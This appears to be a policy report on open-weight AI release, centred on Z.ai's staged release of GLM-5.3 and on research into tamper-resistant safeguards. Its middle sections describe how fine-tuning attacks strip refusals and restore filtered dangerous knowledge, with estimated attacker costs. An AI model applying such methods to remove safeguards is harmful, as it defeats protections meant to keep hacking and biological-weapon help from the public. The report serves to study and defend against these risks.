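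Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the model's progress in exploiting flaws went beyond what its designers had aimed for.

Z.ai announced a three-stage release in a statement quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. First, selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai would then widen access and open its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model). Finally, it would publish the weights after finishing the safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe the same sequence.

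In practice the stages overlapped. Interconnects notes that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, which starts at $18 a month, had the model the day it was announced. They probably had a more limited version than the partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests. The company also screened requests and monitored the model's reasoning. The API was due on 18 August but came late, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*.

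KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August as the final date, when the weights became available on Hugging Face, but noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the 25th. The licence lets almost anyone use the model freely, but companies that host models for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Noze counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September, along with several compressed versions made by volunteers.

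The delay gave security partners a short time to work with the model before attackers could get the weights, and gave everyone else a warning. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, reports that engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel tested how well GLM-5.3 finds bugs, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged organisations on 17 August to scan their systems with AI before attackers did. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights.

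It's much less clear that the delay made the model itself safer. Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, but the download page has no results from the safety evaluation and no information about whether Z.ai changed anything because of it. Changes to Z.ai's hosted filters don't affect anyone who downloads the weights, as the company admitted in its announcement. Z.ai also set a release date before the tests were finished, which helps customers plan but makes it awkward to stop if the tests go badly.

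Two weeks is also short compared with GLM-5.2's lag behind the best closed models in hacking, which UK AISI had found to be four to seven months. Two more weeks would lengthen such a lag by 7% to 11%.

### Delays at other labs

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, a gap nearly as long as Z.ai's. Its countdown page, *Kimi K3*, promoted the coming weights but gave no safety reason for the wait. The wait may even have been inconvenient for Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers within three days because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

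Even so, the gap was useful to outsiders. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Z.ai gave them no such chance with GLM-5.2. According to Dataconomy, the company offered the model to subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download.

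The test of Kimi K3 also shows the limits of a hosted stage. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the two institutes to run only some of their tests, which made their estimate of its overall hacking ability less certain than their estimates for other models. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks. Moonshot still published the model on schedule, because an outside test before release can inform the developer's decision but cannot change it without the developer's agreement.

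Other labs have waited for various reasons. DeepSeek let people use an early version of its R1 reasoning model online in November 2024 and published the finished model's weights two months later, but did not present the delay as a safety measure. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Alibaba showed a preview of Qwen3.8-Max three days after Kimi K3's launch and promised to release the weights later. In July 2023 Meta held back the 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2 because it had not had time for enough adversarial testing, although it published the larger 70-billion version at once. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, on the grounds that nobody can take weights back. OpenAI published the model less than a month later.

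These cases suggest that developers often host a model on their own servers before they publish it, for commercial or technical reasons. A safety rule requiring outside testing during those days would therefore disrupt their plans less than one that added a new delay.

### The comparison with disclosing software flaws

Thinking Machines compares staged release with the way security researchers report software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees not to publish the details for a fixed time, often 90 days. The maker writes a fix, and many users have installed it by the time the researcher publishes. The deadline also puts pressure on makers that would rather do nothing.

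Early access to a model that is good at finding flaws can work in a similar way. Anthropic used this approach when it gave a small group of organisations its Mythos Preview model before others could use it. But such a model can find flaws in any software, including programs that nobody has written yet. One company can't fix this problem as it could fix a single flaw, and there is no point at which the danger is over.

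Z.ai's own figures show how far two weeks falls short. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, the company opened a public record of flaws that its GLM models had found in open-source software. According to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), the record held 2,436 flaws, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping 2,383 secret while maintainers worked on them. To correct all of those before the weights came out, maintainers would have had to deal with

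2,383 ÷ 14 ≈ 170 flaws a day.

Many maintainers are volunteers. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could search the same programs and find some of the same flaws before the fixes were ready. A delay timed to the disclosure of flaws would last closer to three months than two weeks.

The comparison works even less well for biology, where a few months' notice would not be long enough to produce a vaccine.

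### Keeping part of the model back

Engineers have proposed ways to let people run most of a model without giving them all of it. *Open Technical Problems* treats these methods as possible steps before a full release, but it examines three and finds none ready for frontier models.

In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can then refuse to serve a user who misbehaves. But the two computers must exchange data for every token the model produces. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a coding task that needs 75,000 tokens, about what GLM-5.3 uses on Z.ai's own coding test, would spend

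75,000 × 0.05 = 3,750 seconds

waiting for the network, or just over an hour. At its normal speed of about 90 tokens per second, GLM-5.3 would finish the whole task in about 14 minutes. The user also loses the ability to work offline.

The withheld layers may not stay secret either. An attacker can train a replacement for them by studying their inputs and outputs. *Open Technical Problems* says that attackers can easily rebuild a small withheld part, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. Withholding more layers should make this harder, but nobody has measured how much harder in a large model, and each extra layer kept on the server makes the model less open.

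Hardware locking ties a model to particular chips. The file would stay encrypted, and only a chip with the right key could run it, so a copy would be useless elsewhere. Every user would need a secure chip, and someone would have to issue and withdraw the keys. Many smaller developers and users could not afford such chips, and breaking one chip might expose the weights. Tse and colleagues call this kind of encryption promising but note that nobody has shown it working at frontier scale.

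A developer could also publish a model in a form that works only on questions the developer has encrypted. The technique, called homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is so slow that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Even the smallest GPT-2 has more than that, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

### Will a rival publish first?

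Interconnects argues that Z.ai's precautions barely matter, because if GLM-5.3 does not give everyone strong hacking ability, another model soon will. The Brown graduates' copy of GPT-2 supports this argument, as does the number of competing models in 2026. Kimi K3 was already public when Z.ai announced its delay, and it scored 80.0 on finding flaws, not far below GLM-5.3's 84.5. But it scored only 32.2 on turning flaws into attacks, compared with GLM-5.3's 54.4, so the delay withheld a level of attack ability that Kimi K3's users did not already have.

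The argument is also stronger against long delays than short ones. Suppose that rivals are equally likely to publish a matching model on any given day, and that the average wait for one is 60 days. A delay of 14 days then postpones public access to the ability by an average of

60 × (1 − e^(−14/60)) ≈ 12.5 days,

so nearly all of the delay counts. A delay of 180 days postpones it by only about 57 days on average, because a rival will usually have published by then. The 60 days are invented, but whatever the true figure, a developer that waits much longer than its rivals pays the full commercial cost of the delay and gets only part of the benefit.

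Delaying a release can put a developer at a large competitive disadvantage. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and says this is probably the main reason Chinese labs stay near the frontier. A lab that relies on fast releases has little reason to add months of testing unless its rivals do too. Voluntary staging is therefore likely to remain short, and a minimum period for all developers would achieve more than the same delay by one company.

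According to *Staged release*, staging probably matters little when a new model is only slightly better than existing ones, or when a lab already tests and monitors its models well, but it will probably matter more once modest gains could make catastrophic misuse possible. The jump in ExploitBench scores suggests that models' hacking ability is already close to that point.

### Does hosted use predict what people will do with the weights?

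People who use a hosted model know that the developer can read their requests, so someone planning a crime has good reason to wait until the weights are released. If the developer sees little misuse while the model is hosted, that may only mean that criminals are waiting. The service's filters also keep the developer from seeing what the model would do without them.

Even a representative sample of testers can miss rare misuse. If 300 testers use a model and none of them misuses it, the true rate of misuse could be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). At that rate, the first 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 would include about 940 by people who misuse it. Developers also learn little about how strangers would use a model if they choose testers for their trustworthiness.

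A fine-tuning service comes closer to the conditions of an open release, because customers can change the model. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that a developer using such a service as a release stage would not want to restrict the training data, so malicious customers would have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This seems too hopeful, since they would still worry about being reported to the police. A developer can learn more about determined attackers by removing the safeguards itself and testing the resulting model. Hosted use is better for discovering problems nobody thought to test for, such as people using a harmless feature for a harmful purpose.

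### Who counts as an approved user?

Companies that already know the developer usually get early access first. A large software firm can ask for it, while a small hospital or a ministry in a poor country may not hear about the programme until it is over. Early access is meant to give defenders time to prepare, so limiting it to well-connected defenders leaves the weakest ones exposed when the weights are released. Choosing who gets access also lets the developer reward its customers and shut out critics.

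A developer could partly address this by publishing its criteria, reserving places for public bodies and small organisations, and letting an outside group review refusals. But each additional person who receives the weights makes a leak like LLaMA's more likely. Widening hosted access avoids that problem because users never receive the weights.

Some defenders do not need access to the model. Axios reports that Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked. The maintainers receive a list of flaws without having to be a partner, rent chips or know how to run the model. However, they have to trust Z.ai with a list of unfixed flaws, and they still have to find time to fix them.

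## Can a model's safeguards survive once its weights are public?

A staged release usually ends with weights that anyone can download. The only safeguards left are then those built into the weights, and anyone with a copy can change the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning more difficult. How difficult depends on the method and the kind of harm.

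### Why filters and refusals come off easily

The host of a closed model usually runs separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A developer can publish the same classifiers with an open-weight model, and a company that runs a public chatbot may want to use them. But the model works just as well without them, so someone who wants dangerous answers can leave them out.

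A model's refusals are part of its weights, but a little fine-tuning can undo them. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and the developer teaches it to refuse afterwards, with far less data. This later training changes how the model responds to a question about a dangerous virus but leaves in place what it learned about viruses. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model give harmful answers.

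Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to fine-tune one themselves, because someone else already has. CFG reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. According to *Open Technical Problems*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

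A more durable safeguard has to address the dangerous knowledge itself. Researchers have tried keeping it out of the model from the start, training the model so that later changes don't restore it, and confining it to parts of the model that the developer can delete.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published test of the first idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, on the theory that an attacker cannot easily recover knowledge that a model never learned.

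Their filter has two stages. A simple program searches every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these words and pass straight through. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then reads the rest and decides which are really about dangerous biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model did. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that comes to

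80 × 36 × $4 ≈ $11,500.

In practice, the researchers often used a simpler version of the filter. For the first 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, about one in twelve. For the last 50 billion, they compared this version with the full two-stage filter, which removed about half as many documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension.

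They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates, each after a small batch of text) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models that relied on the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

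But a model can use dangerous text that it never trained on. When the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, the filtered models did well. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is more reassuring for a single fact than for a long project, in which a model might combine hundreds of papers that a novice would struggle to follow. A model with no background in the subject might also search badly, as human novices do, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

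The filtered models were also much weaker than the models that worry governments. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions and never turned any of the models into chatbots or agents.

OpenAI filtered biology documents out of the training data for gpt-oss, a stronger model, but the company's own study found that this did little, according to *Open Technical Problems*. The reason is hard to establish, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it. The filter may have let too much through. A large model may also need very little text to learn a subject, as an old example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model picked up basic French from stray phrases in some of them.

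### Do finer filters and larger models help?

Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering single tokens in the training data instead of whole documents. Their filter either hides a risky token from the model or stops the model from learning to predict it, and leaves the rest of the document in place. They tested it by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents did, and preserved more ability in biology.

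The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering was also ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. It also did not make the models harder to train to refuse medical questions, although earlier work on toxic text had suggested it might.

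Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on specialised biology models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences much as a chatbot's model predicts words. They trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion weights with and without the proteins of viruses. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins was again wider at larger sizes, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences almost entirely closed it. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 and cost $47 to $79.

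This result may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two attacks differed in size. Restoring the largest protein model took roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, estimated with the usual formula for training compute, or 0.25% to 0.4% of the number used in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used to train their models. A longer attack on those models might have worked too. The protein researchers also had ideal training data, since public databases hold the exact sequences they had removed. They measured how well a model predicts viral proteins, which is not a direct measure of its ability to cause harm.

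Restoring the protein model with 3 billion weights took at least three times as much compute as restoring the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think this increase with size could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their hope is reasonable, but Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights in total as the largest model in any of these three studies. Larger models also learn more from each example, which helps an attacker as well as the developer.

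### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch. A developer with a finished model would prefer to add protection to it, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do so.

Some of these methods try to erase knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning. One of the best known, circuit breaking, trains the model until dangerous questions produce quite different internal signals than before, while keeping the signals for harmless questions the same. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous abstract included in the prompt, which filtering could not do. Adding it to a filtered model gave better protection than either method alone. But none of their models, including those with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the dangerous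 text.

Other methods rehearse the attack. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*, is a recent example. It records how far the simulated attack moved every weight, a set of numbers called δ, and trains the model to make this quantity small:

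α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ).

θ stands for the model's weights, and L measures how far its answers are from safe ones. The first term covers the model after the attack, the second covers it before, and α sets the balance between them. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses the same δ for many rounds of training before computing a new one.

PATCHER was tested mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on one collection of harmful examples, the protected model gave harmful answers to 18% of test requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. With a different collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. The protection therefore depended heavily on which examples the attacker used, and a real attacker can try several collections.

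Defences of this kind have done poorly in independent tests. Their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to *Open Technical Problems*, the best ones fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored the results from 0 (no useful help with harmful requests) to 1 (full and convincing help). Every model reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack while keeping most of its general ability. Five of the models had special defences, but one of these five averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model it was based on.

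A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much worse at answering general knowledge questions. Before any attack, the model answered only 18% of a set of these questions correctly with TAR, against about 45% without it. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it was a real loss of ability. No developer who wants people to use a model would accept that.

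*TamperBench* does not cover PATCHER, and its main tests use models with at most 8 billion weights. A few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar or worse results. *TamperBench* covers only attempts to make refusals last, so it does not contradict the findings on filtering.

### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. He was referring to GRAM, a method that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

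GRAM adds small blocks of weights, called modules, to every layer of a language model, one for each risky subject. If x is the signal that enters this part of a layer, the signal that leaves it is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Ordinary text trains the core, which is the rest of the model. When a text about virology comes up, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the core learns from only some of these texts. Letting the core learn from more of them makes the complete model better at virology, but leaves more behind when the developer deletes the module.

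A developer could delete the virology module, publish the rest, and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate run for each.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and code, plus a small amount of material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting the module for a subject reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering did, and barely changed its other abilities. In further tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, the effect grew with model size, as it does for filtering.

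GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Developers will never label every risky document correctly, so the researchers tested both methods with labels on only half of the training data. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted text on the risky subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. A module that has specialised in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too. Even perfect removal would not bring these percentages to zero, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English.

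The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is thin. The researchers attacked it with about 500,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data could recover part of the ability. Their tests measured how well models predict text, not how well models carry out tasks. They also did not check whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. No outside group appears to have published a test of the method since July.

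Releasing the core openly would also make the withheld modules a new target for thieves. In the 800-million-weight model, each module has about 49 million weights, or only about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the core were already public, leaking that one file would restore the ability for everyone.

### How to test for tampering

A useful test of a safeguard imitates a determined attacker with a realistic budget, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did. Weaker tests mislead in several ways, most of which make the safeguard look better than it is.

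One problem is giving up too soon. Fine-tuning has many settings, such as how fast the weights change and how long training lasts, and a defence may hold under most of them. Suppose that 5% of settings break it. A tester who tries one setting will probably report success, but an attacker who tries 40 has a

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

chance of finding one that works. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack for this reason.

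Testers can also choose an attack that is too weak. A defence called Booster did well against a short attack in which only 2% of the examples were harmful, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept the score below 0.82. The weak attack is a fair test for a company that offers a fine-tuning service and screens its customers' data, but not for a published model, because nobody screens the data people use on their own machines.

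Besides fine-tuning a model, people can merge it with another, compress it, cut parts out, or alter its internal signals while it runs. A defence against one kind of tampering may fail against another. *Open Technical Problems* notes that most studies of tamper resistance have tested only fine-tuning.

A test can also exaggerate the danger if it measures only whether a model complies. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack that made Qwen3-8B most compliant, regardless of side effects, the model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired will agree to help with anything but may be unable to do so. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

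Testing whether an attack has restored dangerous knowledge requires as much care in choosing the questions as in designing the attack. Always choosing the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model can learn that trick from fine-tuning and appear to have recovered dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

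Finally, a tester needs to know what the model could have done without the safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody can say how much of the lost ability this recovered without knowing how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. Training an unfiltered version of a large model just for comparison would cost far too much, so developers will have to rely on trends from smaller models.

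### What tampering costs an attacker

The steps and tokens used to measure a fine-tuning attack can easily be converted into dollars, which mean more to a policymaker. The four fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the most demanding kind took close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. An attack of 500 steps on the same model would cost about $2.50.

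| Safeguard | Weights in the model | Attack | Time on one chip | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals or unlearning | 6.9 billion | 500 steps | Half an hour | About $2.50 | Usually undone |
| Filtered text | 6.9 billion | About 10,000 steps | 10 hours | About $50 | Mostly held |
| Filtered viral proteins | 3 billion | About 1 billion tokens | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 | Undone |

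Maiwald and colleagues also write that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models largely withstood an attack costing roughly that much, so the figure is better read as a minimum. Still, a cost of $500 would probably not stop someone who can afford $50.

The bill is higher for a frontier model, though not by as much as its size suggests. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens would take

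6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

That would take about 130 chip-hours, or $660, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Memory is the harder constraint. Adjusting every weight typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which would fill more than 300 H200s. Renting that many for a day would cost about $38,000, and few people know how to make them work together. This supports the view of Tse and colleagues that mainly well-resourced groups will misuse the largest models. But attackers can reduce the bill by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

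The training material may cost more than the chips. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good set of documents for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than WMDP, which was deliberately kept fairly harmless. This obstacle exists only where the knowledge is scarce, and the protein researchers were able to download everything they needed.

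An attacker also has to pay only once. If a group spends $50,000 restoring a filtered model and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages $50 per person. A filter would therefore stop most novices only as long as nobody more capable shares a restored version. A state laboratory or a wealthy criminal group could pay the full cost itself.

### Why these methods suit biology better than hacking

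Filtering and modular training work best on knowledge that is precise, rare and concentrated in a small share of documents, as much of specialised virology is. A model cannot infer the details of a laboratory method from novels and news reports, and most users would never notice their absence. In the protein study, for example, when the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, so it had not inferred the missing ones from related families.

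Deciding how much to remove is still difficult. According to *Open Technical Problems*, studies so far suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic within it. A developer may therefore have to remove a good deal of useful biology to be sure of removing the dangerous part. The model would then be less useful to vaccine researchers, unless they could use a complete version on the developer's servers.

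Filtering does much less to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Two teams that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering cannot prevent simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model can show them without knowing any particular fact.

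Hacking is the hardest skill to keep out of a model, because most of it is ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of the code as fixing it. On simulated networks, gpt-oss failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, so a better all-round agent would also have been a better hacker. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still end up with a model that hacks well. Anyone can also download old software with known flaws for a model to practice on, and a computer can check whether an attack worked.

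GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers about security, while general programming stayed in the core. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into computers, so the result doesn't show that hacking can be separated from programming. Unless someone shows that it can, a developer should assume that whatever hacking ability a model has when it is published will be available to everyone who downloads it.

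## Can voluntary standards, licences and hosting platforms replace legal rules?

People can undo most safeguards after a model's release, so a great deal depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. Most countries have no law on what a developer must do when a model fails a safety test, so the developer decides. Several groups have written voluntary standards to guide that decision. Licences and the rules of hosting platforms are meant to influence what people do with the weights after release.

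### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The most detailed standard for open weights is the one that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- deployment environment: where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there;
- threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources;
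- enabling capability: which dangerous tasks the model can do after a skilled attacker has fine-tuned it;
- societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the risk it creates exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release one year can therefore be acceptable the next. To place a model in one of three zones, Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement of the four dimensions and give no formula for combining them.

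| Zone | Risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer hosted access while deciding about the weights |
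| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Suppose a lab has trained a model with 400 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the file takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on two H200 chips, so a skilled developer with one server could modify it. Most ordinary users could not, but they could use a version that someone else had modified, so the lab has to count all of them as possible threats. It also has to assume that many companies will host the model, some without filters.

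The lab then tests the model with its safeguards removed. The model gives novices no useful help with pathogens, but it completes a simulated attack on a small company's network in four of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the best available open-weight model. Large software companies could fix the flaws it finds within weeks, but many hospitals would take months to install the fixes. The lab rates the model yellow, gives defenders hosted access and holds back the weights. If the model had given novices substantial help in making a pathogen, the rating would probably have been red.

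The lab cannot fully publish a model rated yellow, because full publication requires a green rating. For a green rating, the risk must be acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and no lab knows how to make safeguards that cannot be removed. The lab can wait until defences improve, or until a rival publishes an equally capable model and releasing the lab's own model adds less risk. Another lab could rate the same model green if it expected hospitals to install updates faster.

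The framework's strictest checks will also rarely apply. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, but open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been exempt, because newer OpenAI models are better at hacking.

More concretely, Z.ai's framework recommends that developers fine-tune their own model to be harmful, and measure the result, before they release it. GLM-5.3's download page had no results from such a test, but Z.ai released that model before it published the framework, so its next release will show whether it follows its own advice.

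### Other standards and who has signed them

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, published guidance in July 2024. According to Tse and colleagues, it extends responsibility beyond a model's original developer to companies that adapt, host or build on the model. This matches how people use open weights, but it helps only if those companies take part.

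In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes tying openness to demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open, but frontier models above a safety threshold would go only to researchers whose identity and credentials the developer has checked. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use a model in a closed computing environment without receiving its weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers. The main difference from Z.ai's proposal is that CFG wants government AI safety institutes to lead the work of setting thresholds.

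The 2024 Seoul commitments are less specific about open weights but require more of companies when a test goes badly. At a summit that May, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies that define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Zhang describes the resulting policies as sets of if-then promises, such as restricting a model to verified users if it reaches a certain level of hacking ability. Zhang adds that these policies remain largely untested and may not hold under pressure.

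Several publishers of open weights signed the Seoul commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so the makers of the two strongest open-weight models in December 2026 were not among the original signatories. However, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent joined separate Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, which included a promise to test models by attacking them.

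Some signatories have done little to follow through. In July 2025, five months after the deadline for publishing the policies, CFG found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, which included no tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta had a safety policy but released Llama 4 without a public assessment against it. Amazon has published a *Frontier Model Safety Framework* that sets out how the company will identify, assess and manage severe risks.

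### How many releases come with safety tests?

Very few developers report testing what happens when someone tampers with their model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documents for ten popular model families released between January and October 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned some form of safe data curation, though two of these gave it only a few sentences. Only gpt-oss's documents reported tampering tests. None mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release for safety, or tools for tracing modified copies. Developers may have done work that they did not write up, so these figures measure only what they disclosed.

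A larger survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model to its users, and 376 cards included something specific about safety. But many of these passages only warn that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested it or when its safeguards failed. So at most 376 cards reported a real safety evaluation, and probably far fewer did. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

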